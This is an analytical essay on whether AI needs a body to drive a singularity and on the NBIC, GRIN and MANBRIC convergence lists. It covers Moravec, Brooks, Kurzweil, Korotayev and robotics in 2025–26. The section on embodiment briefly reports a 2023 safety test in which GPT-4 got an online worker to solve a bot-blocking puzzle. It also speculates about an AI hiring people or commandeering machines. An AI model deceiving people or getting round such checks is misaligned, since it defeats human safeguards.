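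## Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil: whether the driver needs a body

Joy and Kurzweil both listed robotics, but Joy meant machines that move about and multiply, while Kurzweil meant AI, with or without a body. This difference raises two separate claims. The first is that a mind needs a body to become intelligent, in which case AI could not bring about a singularity without robotics. The second is that a mind needs a body to change the physical world. If only the second is true, AI might surpass people while still confined to computers, and robots would affect how soon the physical world changed.

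The best-known arguments for bodies come from two roboticists, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University and Rodney Brooks of MIT.

### How much computing a brain needs

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and found the machine far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field only needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were about a million times too slow. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he raised his estimate of the brain's power twice over the next 25 years.

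| Year | Method | Operations a second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Count the brain's switching operations | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | Scale up from the retina by number of neurons | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | Scale up from the retina by volume | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

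The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suited his purpose because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that it looks for edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The calculation is then:

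- 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 10 million detections a second
- 10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second for the retina
- 1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions a second for the brain

The last step is the least reliable. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but its area is about 11 square centimetres. It is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, so its volume is about 0.27 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only about 5,500 times as large. That would make his estimate 18 times too high. The neuron counts in the same paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a multiplier of only 1,000.

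Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so matching Deep Blue would have taken about 3 trillion instructions a second. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess, though nobody had measured it. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better software had reduced the searching needed by a factor of 10,000, so a level of skill does not correspond to a fixed amount of computing.

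Moravec's forecast does not depend much on the exact number. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years. The hardware also arrived on time. In January 2025 Nvidia released a $2,000 graphics card (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars) that does about 100 trillion ordinary calculations a second. Calculations on a graphics card are not quite the same as instructions, but the result is close for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

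### Why moving is harder than reasoning

Moravec expected robots to use this computing power. In the early 1970s, researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year university student. The results shocked them because, according to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, a computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a robot could barely find and move the pieces.

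This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox, and Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have seen and moved for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are very good at it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly without noticing because until recently they had no competition. He estimated that the ordinary computers of 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

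Moravec therefore thought robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Researchers would follow the course of animal evolution, adding a few abilities at a time. The first general-purpose robots, which he expected between 2000 and 2010, would climb stairs and handle most objects by following fixed programs. Those of the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment, those of the 2020s would rehearse tasks in simulation, and those of the 2030s would reason. After 2050, their successors could replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research.

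Engineers now train robots by reward and in simulation, much as Moravec described. But nobody yet sells the robot he expected to come first, and AI learned to reason without it. Moravec partly allowed for this, since he expected the conventional AI industry to perfect reasoning separately and join it to the robots later.

In 1998 Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape slowly being flooded by advancing computer performance. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected computers to match even the peak abilities within half a century. They have since mastered those in the foothills, but progress has been uneven, and computers became good at conversation well before they became good at handling objects.

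The evolutionary explanation does not predict this order well. Sight is far older than language, yet by 2015 programs could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as a person, several years before any could hold a fluent conversation. The amount of training data available may explain the order better. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Nobody had been recording what hands do on a similar scale. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours of robots handling objects, or about 31 years.

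### Brooks: intelligence from sensing and acting

Moravec treated robotics as the quickest way to intelligence, though he had also argued that mobility and sharp vision were necessary for it. Brooks built a method on that idea. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he criticised AI researchers for assuming that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. In a classic puzzle, a program works out how a monkey can reach bananas by moving a box, but a person has already chosen to describe the scene in terms of boxes and bananas. A robot checking whether the bananas are rotten would need a different description, and producing the right one is much of the work.

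His alternative was the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must get its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals in physical action. Such a system needs no detailed internal map, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date. He wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest".

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger at close range, and added the pushes together to choose a direction. The middle layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lower layers kept the robot from hitting anything. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.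 They looked purposeful, although no part of the program represented the chase as a whole.

Like Moravec, Brooks appealed to evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and survive. One could reply that progress became fast because symbols appeared, so AI researchers should start with symbols. Brooks answered that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his. This was true of the robots of the 1980s but does not show that every intelligent system must begin as a robot.

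Brooks's view of the singularity follows from the same outlook. In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he accepted that people are machines and that engineers could eventually build others as intelligent. But he expected the singularity to be "a period, not an event", in which embodied machines gradually improved and people added more technology to their own bodies. He thought people would stay ahead of the robots by adopting any technology used in them. This assumes that anything that improves a robot can also improve a person, and the slow progress of brain implants suggests otherwise.

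Brooks listed four abilities that any true artificial general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought achieving them all might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, AI has far exceeded a four-year-old's language and can name more objects than any toddler. Its social understanding is harder to judge, and no robot has the all-round dexterity of a six-year-old. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, doubted the singularity in the same magazine because he did not see how machines would match what people can do with their fingers, even if they became more intelligent.

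### What language models show

Large language models are strong evidence against the claim that a mind needs its own body to become intelligent. Developers trained the early ones entirely on text, the kind of input that Brooks had dismissed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he had no idea they would be the next big advance in AI. He still thinks they produce what sounds like an answer rather than reliable facts, but he praises the progress of coding assistants.

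*Post-Embodied AI*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, grants that a chess program needs no body and asks whether the same is true of general intelligence. It points out that even words such as "above" and "through" have a physical side. A defender of embodiment could add that language models depend on other people's physical experience. The people who wrote the training text had felt heat and dropped cups, and a model can learn from their descriptions that cups break. On this view, bodies were necessary, though the model did not need its own. That weaker claim may well be true, but it gives an AI developer no reason to build a robot.

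Research on infants supports another version of the argument. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* proposes that babies teach themselves by exploring without a particular goal, while sight, sound and touch give them overlapping information about the same events. This may help explain why children need so little language to learn. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas developers have trained models on more than ten trillion. A body could therefore make learning very efficient, even if it isn't necessary.

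In *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks published in 1993, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that researchers could study complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments would cost less and avoid many mechanical problems. Today's coding agents work in the kind of environment Etzioni described. They run a program, read the error message and try again, so they learn the results of their actions without a body.

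### Kurzweil's reply

In 2005, Kurzweil argued that the important part of "R" (robotics) is strong AI, a point he later repeated in the documentary *Transcendent Man*. He noted that people usually emphasise robotics because they think intelligence needs a physical presence to affect the world. He disagreed, arguing that physical skill is itself part of intelligence, since more than half of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. He also argued that an intelligence will find ways to influence the world, including by creating "its own means for embodiment".

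Defining R as strong AI is reasonable if the question is what would start an intelligence explosion. An AI that designs better AI needs computers, which people already build and maintain. But the definition leaves out what Joy feared most, machines multiplying in the physical world.

The point about the cerebellum is a problem for Kurzweil. If physical skill is a fundamental part of intelligence, an AI that cannot tie a shoelace has not reached the human level, however well it reasons. Yet he has long tied his 2029 forecast to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in a typed conversation. Popular Science's *The Future of Robots* (2006), published alongside an interview with Kurzweil, set a higher standard. It called human-level androids the ultimate challenge in AI because building them requires understanding physical skill as well as thought.

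We also can't learn much from neuron counts about how closely skill and reasoning are connected. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and had slurred speech, but she was married with a daughter, and her intellectual impairment was mild at most. Thought seems to depend less on the cerebellum than we would expect from its number of neurons.

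### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Whether an AI could soon create its own body depends partly on how good robots already are. The most promising recent work uses general-purpose robot models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. One model can control several kinds of robot and do many tasks without a separate program for each.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported in November 2025 that its π*0.6 model had improved by practising and learning from its mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The model made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In January 2026 another Californian company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without human help.

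Humanoids have also begun to do paid work, usually one task in one place. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. Agility Robotics said the same month that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with more than half a million ordinary industrial robots installed in 2024.

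Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In January 2026 he complained that humanoid robots were unsafe to stand near while walking, could not get up after a fall, and ran for minutes rather than hours between charges. He also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. They mostly record what hands look like, whereas people rely heavily on touch and force, as when they find a key in a pocket.

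In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home. The homes in company videos were like film sets, with wide paths and no people. He added that no robot could reliably do even one of the main tasks of physically caring for elderly people, such as helping them out of bed.

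Brooks has a commercial interest, since his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But he has more experience than most of his opponents. He co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and a factory robot from a later company of his ran for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of about four years without a break. The BMW trial lasted only 1,250 hours. His word "pathetic" is harder to test, because he allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

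Robot taxis are further ahead, but they depend on people too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars from Google's sister company Waymo came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars often sent requests to remote workers to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks says Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

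### How long would embodiment take?

An AI can already influence the world through people. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model, with some help from the testers, persuaded an online worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. A more capable AI with money could hire engineers or rent a laboratory within hours, and it could control machines already connected to the Internet. If using people and machines this way counts as embodiment, Kurzweil is right and the delay is short, but the AI would work only as fast as they do.

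An AI would take longer to get a capable body of its own, and how much longer depends on what limits robots. If the problem is mainly software, a very intelligent AI might solve it quickly. As Moravec noted, once one robot learns a skill, engineers can copy it to all the others, so an update could improve every existing machine overnight.

Remote control offers a rough test, because it puts a human mind in control of a robot's body. In October 2025 a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, a home robot from the company 1X, while an employee operated it remotely. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Some of the slowness came from the remote link and the operator's lack of touch, and a better mind might learn to use the same body more skilfully. Still, human intelligence was clearly not enough to make the robot as dexterous as a person. Better motors and touch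 sensors would have to come from laboratories and factories, where an AI could speed up design much more easily than testing.

Large numbers of robots would take longer still. If production doubled each year from 13,000 humanoids in 2025, the total made would pass a billion in 2041, or in 2033 if production quadrupled each year. Raw materials need not prevent this, since a billion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would have a mass of 60 million tonnes, less than half the mass of the vehicles the world makes in a year. But factories take time to convert. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and, despite wartime urgency, did not reach a rate of one aircraft an hour until 1944.

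Kurzweil's timetable also has a long gap between human-level AI, which he expected in 2029, and people being able to change their physical bodies at will, which he expected only in the 2040s with the help of nanotechnology. Large-scale embodiment therefore seems likely to take years even for a superintelligence, unless it finds a much faster way to manufacture things. It could do a great deal on computers in the meantime.

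### What Musk says robots add

Elon Musk, who runs both an AI business and the robot maker Tesla, told the podcaster Tim Pool in a December interview that "we're in the singularity". In the interview, which is linked in RealClearPolitics' *The Singularity, the End of Labor and the Arrival of Robots* (2026), he also discussed the end of traditional human labour and the arrival of billions of humanoid robots, and predicted a "universal epic income" within five to ten years. In this picture, AI supplies the intelligence and robots use it to produce goods and services.

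Musk had given a more specific argument in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of its software's intelligence, its chips' power and its dexterity, and that all three are growing exponentially. Robots would then also start to build more robots, a source of growth that economists have studied separately.

Multiplying three exponentials only gives a faster exponential. If the three quantities double every one, two and five years, their product doubles about every seven months. The larger problem is that the formula lets progress in one quantity make up for a lack of progress in another. A robot that cannot turn a door handle still cannot open the door if it thinks twice as fast. For many jobs, a robot's usefulness depends more on the weakest of the three quantities, which is dexterity, than on their product.

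Musk had said that thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in the company's factories by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he acknowledged that the factories were not yet using them in any material way.

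## NBIC, GRIN and MANBRIC: lists built on convergence

NBIC, GRIN and MANBRIC are older than Musk's formula and are based on *convergence*, the claim that separate technologies increasingly share methods and speed one another up. This is a stronger claim than Musk's formula requires, since the formula multiplies trends that could each continue without the others. If technologies do converge, their combination is the driver, so no single one has to be. NBIC stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. GRIN stands for genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. MANBRIC covers medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies.

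### Four fields that meet at the nanoscale

NBIC comes from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held in December 2001. *The Strategy for Converging Technologies* (2003), a critical bulletin from the Canadian campaign organisation ETC Group, puts attendance at 81 people from government, universities and industry. Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist there, edited the workshop's report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

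The case for combining the four fields starts from the fact that they all deal with structures measured in nanometres. A strand of DNA is about 2 nanometres wide, the gap between two brain cells at a synapse is about 20, and the smallest parts of a transistor in 2001 measured less than 100. Instruments that can image and move matter at this scale should therefore help biologists, neuroscientists and chip designers alike. Roco and Bainbridge called this "material unity at the nanoscale".

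The fields can also provide tools for one another. *How our mastery of base code is transforming how we think about* (ASU College of Global Futures, 2021), which defends the NBIC idea, gives several examples. Nanotechnology can help read DNA faster, computers can design new genetic sequences and interpret brain signals, and biotechnology can make materials and control neurons precisely.

Cognitive science takes the place that Joy and Kurzweil gave to robotics because Roco and Bainbridge wanted to improve people. To help someone learn faster or work better in a team, an engineer has to know how people learn and communicate. In a short verse in the report, cognitive scientists think of something, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it, and information technologists monitor and control it. The report lists robots better suited to human goals and personalities among the expected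 benefits, but it does not treat robotics as a separate field.

The report proposes a national research programme, not a theory of the singularity, and the organisers asked for projects that could work within ten to twenty years. One was a "Human Cognome Project" to map the mind as biologists had mapped the genome. Another was a device called the Communicator, which would reveal a speaker's inner state by measuring signs such as heartbeat and sweating. None of this requires a greater-than-human mind, and the plan contains no runaway feedback loop. The report comes closest to Vinge's ideas in Roco's hope for an "interconnected virtual brain" linking the Earth's communities, which resembles Vinge's Internet scenario.

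James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did make large claims for intelligent machines in one chapter. He expected that scientists who understood the brain could create "a new species of intelligent machine systems". He thought these machines might produce enough wealth within half a century to feed, house and care for everyone in the world. He treated AI as a product of brain research and its importance as economic, and he did not describe machines that design better machines.

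The twenty years are now over. The report predicted fast connections between brains and machines that would transform factory work and control cars, but only a small number of patients have brain implants so far. It also predicted that anyone, anywhere, would have instant access to information in a form suited to them. Smartphones and chatbots have largely achieved that, without any change to the user's body. The predictions that needed only information technology have generally proved more accurate than those that needed all four fields.

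### Garreau's GRIN and the changing human being

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), Joel Garreau, then at the *Washington Post*, argued that people had always aimed their technology at their surroundings and were now starting to aim it at their own memories, metabolisms and children. He thought the GRIN technologies could change people in these ways. Genetics might alter a person's cells, robotics might strengthen the limbs, information technology might connect to the brain, and nanotechnology might work inside the body.

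Much of his evidence came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA was funding work on a vaccine against pain and on ways to let soldiers fight for days without sleep. It had also supported research at Duke University in which a monkey moved a robot arm by thought.

Joy and Kurzweil had treated computing as part of robotics. Garreau gave information technology its own letter because his book depends on the exponential growth of computing, which he calls "the Curve". This growth begins with Moore's law and, as in Kurzweil's account, spreads to the other three fields because they use computers. Garreau adds that the four fields also help one another advance, but his best evidence by far is Moore's law, which covers only information technology.

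GRIN has no letter for AI, which falls partly under robotics and partly under information technology. Garreau's book is about changing people, and AI is one of many means of doing so, along with memory drugs and gene therapy. An AI that designed better AI without changing anyone's body would start an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but by Garreau's test it would matter mainly for its later effects on people.

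Garreau describes three futures, called Heaven, Hell and Prevail. In Heaven, the Curve leads where Kurzweil hoped, and in Hell it leads to the catastrophe that Joy feared. In Prevail, people muddle through, adapting to new technologies and rejecting some. The name comes from William Faulkner's Nobel Prize speech, in which he said that man would not merely endure but prevail. Garreau links this future to Jaron Lanier, who measures progress by the connections between people instead of the power of their machines.

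Heaven and Hell both assume that the Curve determines what happens to society. Brown and Duguid had already criticised Joy for assuming this. Prevail rejects the assumption, so it is more than a halfway point between the other two. Prevail is also hard to test, because almost any future in which people survive and remain recognisably human would fit it.

Garreau's forecast about enhancement is easier to check. He expected humanity to divide into the Enhanced, the Naturals, who could afford enhancement but refused it, and the Rest, who had no access to it. He asked readers to imagine a daughter at law school about fifteen years later, around 2020, whose enhanced classmates had extraordinary memories and could share thoughts silently. Law students now use a technology that can summarise a case in seconds, but it came from information technology, the part of his list that he had least reason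 to connect with changing human nature. It runs in a data centre, and a student without it only has to open an account.

### MANBRIC and the lead given to medicine

Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev base their list on economic history. In *The MANBRIC-Technologies in the Forthcoming Technological Revolution* (2017), they describe a "Cybernetic Revolution" comparable to the agricultural and industrial ones. It began in the 1950s with computers and automation. In its present middle phase, earlier inventions spread and improve. The final phase should begin in the 2030s or 2040s and last until about the 2070s.

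A technology belongs on their list if it helps create "self-regulating systems", which respond to their surroundings with little or no human intervention. Their examples include driverless cars, artificial hearts and programs that trade shares. An insulin pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose is a simple medical example. In the final phase, such systems would spread from machines and software into medicine, farming and the environment.

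Grinin and colleagues expect the breakthrough to start in one narrow field, as the Industrial Revolution started in cotton. British weavers had become so productive that spinners could not keep up, and efforts to mechanise spinning led to inventions that later spread to other industries. They think medicine will play this role next, because it already brings together robots, sensors, gene therapy and new materials, and because people at every income level will pay for health.

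Their main reason is that the world's population is ageing. They cite United Nations forecasts that the number of people over 80 will grow from 200 million to 400 million during the 2030s and 2040s. These people will need treatment, and governments will want older workers to stay healthy for longer. A larger market should attract more research, which would lengthen lives and enlarge the market further. This feedback loop is slow, because longer lives take decades to add many people to the oldest age group.

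The population forecast still looks sound. In 2024 the United Nations expected about 265 million people over 80 by the mid-2030s. It is less clear that demand will produce the breakthrough. Nearly 30 per cent of people in Japan are over 65, and the government has spent heavily on care robots. Yet in a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about one in ten had introduced any. The drug industry had a huge market even while its output per dollar fell for decades, so money does not always overcome the difficulty of the science.

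Grinin and colleagues don't treat the technologies on the list as direct triggers either. They place the revolution within Kondratieff waves, supposed rises and falls in the world economy lasting roughly 40 to 60 years, though many economists doubt that these waves exist. In their theory, new technology never directly starts an upswing, but helps the economy keep growing once something else has started it. The second wave, for example, began with gold discoveries in California and Australia.

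Their forecast for the 2020s has gone wrong. They expected the decade to resemble the 1980s, with somewhat faster development but no new technological system, partly because political institutions and poorer countries needed time to catch up. Instead, AI advanced very quickly, years before the medical breakthrough was due. Their definition of a self-regulating system has held up better than their list of technologies. AI has no letter in MANBRIC, but a coding agent that tests and corrects its own work fits the definition well. They also expected machines to use ordinary language and speech, and this has happened before the changes they thought would come first.

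### Korotayev's singularity of 2027 or 2029

Korotayev has also put a date on the singularity, by a method that does not depend on any list of technologies. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, began with 27 milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had used in his 2005 book. They run from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil had plotted the time from each milestone to the next. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years became 0.02 milestones a year, and found that the rates closely follow

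y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here y is the number of milestones a year and t is the calendar year. The formula gives a rate of about one milestone a century in 1829 and one every thousand years in 29 CE. Its curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. It accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, while the best exponential curve accounts for only 28 per cent. Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil misread his own graph in calling the acceleration exponential.

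A similar list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Modis and Panov worked separately and had no sources in common, and only one milestone has much the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev says he has many complaints about the choice of milestones and their dates, but he began to take the lists seriously when he saw how closely the two curves matched each other and von Foerster's population curve, which also gives 2027 to the nearest year.

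He thinks technology is now departing from hyperbolic growth, as he says population did in the early 1970s. He therefore expects 2027 or 2029 to be a turning point after which the pace of change gradually falls, rather than an explosion. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reaches the same conclusion.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because it appears whenever each milestone is half as far from the end date as the one before. For example, an event 1,000 years before the end is followed by another 500 years later, a rate of 1/500, or 2/1,000. The rate is always 2 divided by the time left, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula. Modis's milestones roughly follow this pattern, with about three entries for every tenfold step towards the present. An author choosing memorable events might produce the same spacing without any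 law of history, because people know recent centuries in much more detail than the Stone Age. Modis and Panov could both have done this even if their sources were entirely different.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) considers a forecaster in the time of Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800. In Modis's own dates, three gaps separate the milestones from the invention of agriculture to about 560 CE. They last roughly 6,090, 2,470 and 1,000 years, each about 40 per cent as long as the one before. A forecaster who assumed that the gaps would keep shrinking at that rate might have predicted a singularity in about 1236.

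The same paper notes that a model in which growth happens in separate steps, as it usually does in real systems, has no singularity. This also weakens Korotayev's milder reading, since the date from the smooth curve then has little to do with when a slowdown must begin. The paper treats some apparent successes as coincidences. For example, an earlier calculation had placed a singularity in income per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008.

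Different methods also give different dates. Panov's own calculation, from much the same list, put the singularity in 2004, and another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, arrived at 1981. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) fits both an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to the milestones in Kurzweil's book. On the bell-shaped curve, each milestone adds more complexity than the last until a peak, after which each adds less. Both curves give dates for the milestones still to come, so future events could in principle show which is more accurate.

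They could do so only if people agreed on what counts as a milestone. Modis's last entry falls in about 1995. From there, Korotayev's formula would put the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027, each as important as the Internet and the human genome together. Deep learning, Covid-19 vaccines and chatbots could fill the first three places, but they could also be counted as a single milestone or as none. Because the choice of milestones is so open, the list cannot show whether progress is about to explode or slow down, and it gives no reason to prefer medicine to AI as the driver.

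### Who decides what converges

The best-known response to the NBIC report came from 25 experts whom the European Commission brought together in December 2003. Nordmann (2004) wrote up their conclusions in *Converging Technologies*. The group defined converging technologies as ones that enable each other "in the pursuit of a common goal". By this definition, nanotechnology and cognitive science converge only when someone wants a result that requires both, not simply because chips and brains are both made of atoms.

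If this is right, convergence is unlikely to become a runaway process, because it advances only as far as people choose to take it. The experts wanted Europe to choose its own goals, such as treating obesity, and to keep the work strictly separate from military research. Other groups had shown how flexible the formula was. A Norwegian researcher, for instance, proposed converging technologies for salmon-rich waters.

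The group also doubted that engineers could work up from molecules to the mind. Meaning, emotion and social life depend on upbringing as well as on the physical brain, and Nordmann warned that some plans for enhancement underestimated how complicated thinking is. The report illustrates this with a story about brain implants that give people instant access to information. About 5 per cent of the implants never work, another 5 per cent of users lose access within three months, and half of the remaining users have to stop what they are doing to concentrate. The product fails because a voice-controlled wristband that does the same things has been on sale for years. This was a good guess about which kind of product people would buy first.

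One of the group's suggested goals is a useful test of its approach. It proposed that information technology, nanotechnology, linguistics, cognitive science and social science should converge on natural language processing, getting computers to handle ordinary language. Computers can now do this very well, but the main advance came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, with little help from linguists or social scientists. Chipmakers did contribute a lot, and since they work at the scale of nanometres, a defender of NBIC could fairly claim half of the success.

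ETC Group objected to NBIC on political grounds and offered a rival acronym, BANG, for bits, atoms, neurons and genes, the basic units of the same four fields. The group thought that NBIC did not bring the fields together as equals and called it "a coup by atomtechnologists", who were claiming that every other technology depended on theirs. It also counted 210 references in the report to defence and war, 97 to disease, 7 to poverty or hunger, and none to the precautionary principle, which advises against actions whose possible harms are serious but uncertain.

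Word counts can indicate what interested workshop participants, but not whether the technologies are merging. ETC Group never denied that they were, and its later definition, *BANG (Bits Atoms Neurons and Genes)/ Converging Technology*, gives synthetic biology and DNA computing as existing examples. The group called for an international treaty on new technologies because it expected convergence to work.

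A more damaging criticism is that such lists follow research funding. According to ETC Group, the officials who led the NBIC project had persuaded the Clinton White House to launch the US nanotechnology programme in 2000. A theory in which all science meets at the nanoscale was convenient for them. Scientists had reasons to go along with it because, as Nordmann points out, the prospect of funding encouraged them to describe themselves as nanoscale researchers. In Europe, the expert group had extended convergence to the social sciences and humanities, but there too the first call for projects came under the nanotechnology budget, according to *The opportunities and challenges of converging technologies* from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

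Convergence can be real even if the idea helps attract funding. STT's *Converging Technologies*, from a Dutch foundation that studies future technology, says that fields are interacting in new ways, whether or not anyone uses the label. But it adds that similar shifts happened before, for example in mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering with electronics. Mechatronics led to anti-lock brakes and better factory robots, but not to a singularity. The criticism about funding also applies less to MANBRIC, because Grinin and colleagues include money in their explanation. They expect medicine to lead because pension funds, governments and patients will pay for it.

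### What real convergence would look like

Spohrer and Engelbart (2003), in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance*, give "converging" two meanings. It can mean that several fields are advancing quickly at the same time, or that they are becoming more connected. Spohrer and Engelbart hoped for both. Only connection could make the combination more powerful than its parts, and even then much depends on the kind of connection.

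Let x be the state of computing, y the state of genetics, and k and c fixed numbers. If geneticists use computers but give nothing back, then

dx/dt = kx and dy/dt = cx

Genetics then improves exponentially, but only because computing does. If computers stopped improving, genetics would advance at a constant rate.

Two fields help each other if each one's rate of progress is proportional to the other's level, so that dx/dt = ky and dy/dt = kx. If they start at the same level, both grow exponentially at the rate k. For a mathematical singularity, each field has to multiply the other's growth, as in dx/dt = kxy and dy/dt = kxy. When x and y are equal, this becomes dx/dt = kx², which again gives hyperbolic growth. The claim that technologies speed one another up could mean any of these, and their consequences are very different.

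One could look for connections between fields in citations, coauthors' backgrounds, or shared tools. Nordmann warned in 2004 that figures for convergence were extremely hard to obtain, because few researchers or patents carried the label. Some studies have measured the mixing of fields more generally.

The philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer tested the nanoscale argument in 2004 by examining who had written more than 600 papers in nanotechnology journals. He found that physicists mostly worked with physicists and chemists with chemists, and that the fields shared little except the prefix "nano". In 2009, Alan Porter and Jan Youtie looked at citations instead and found more mixing, since nanotechnology papers drew on work from many disciplines, with materials science at the centre. Scientists evidently used research from other disciplines more than they collaborated across them.

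Porter and Ismael Rafols studied a longer period, from 1975 to 2005, and six fields that included biotechnology, electrical engineering and neuroscience. The number of disciplines that a typical paper cited rose by about half, but a measure of mixing that accounted for how far apart those disciplines were rose by only about 5 per cent. Researchers drew mostly on neighbouring disciplines. This looks like slow, ordinary convergence, with no sign of a runaway process.

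AI has since become the clearest example of a shared tool. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text, is now also applied to proteins, DNA and robot movements. Diffusion models were used to generate pictures and then to design proteins. Roco and Bainbridge hoped for this sort of convergence between fields, but at the nanoscale rather than through a shared method of computing.

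Even so, sharing a tool does not necessarily bring scientists closer together. In a study of 41 million natural science papers, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower and with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. AI seems to draw researchers towards problems that already have plenty of data.

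Most of the help also goes in one direction. AI has transformed the prediction of protein structures, but biologists have so far done little to speed up progress in AI. Psychologists and neuroscientists contributed more in the past. In 1986, the psychologist David Rumelhart and two other researchers popularised the standard method for training neural networks. Today the strongest two-way link is between AI and chip design. In the equations above, biology currently resembles the field that receives help, while AI and chips resemble a pair that help each other.

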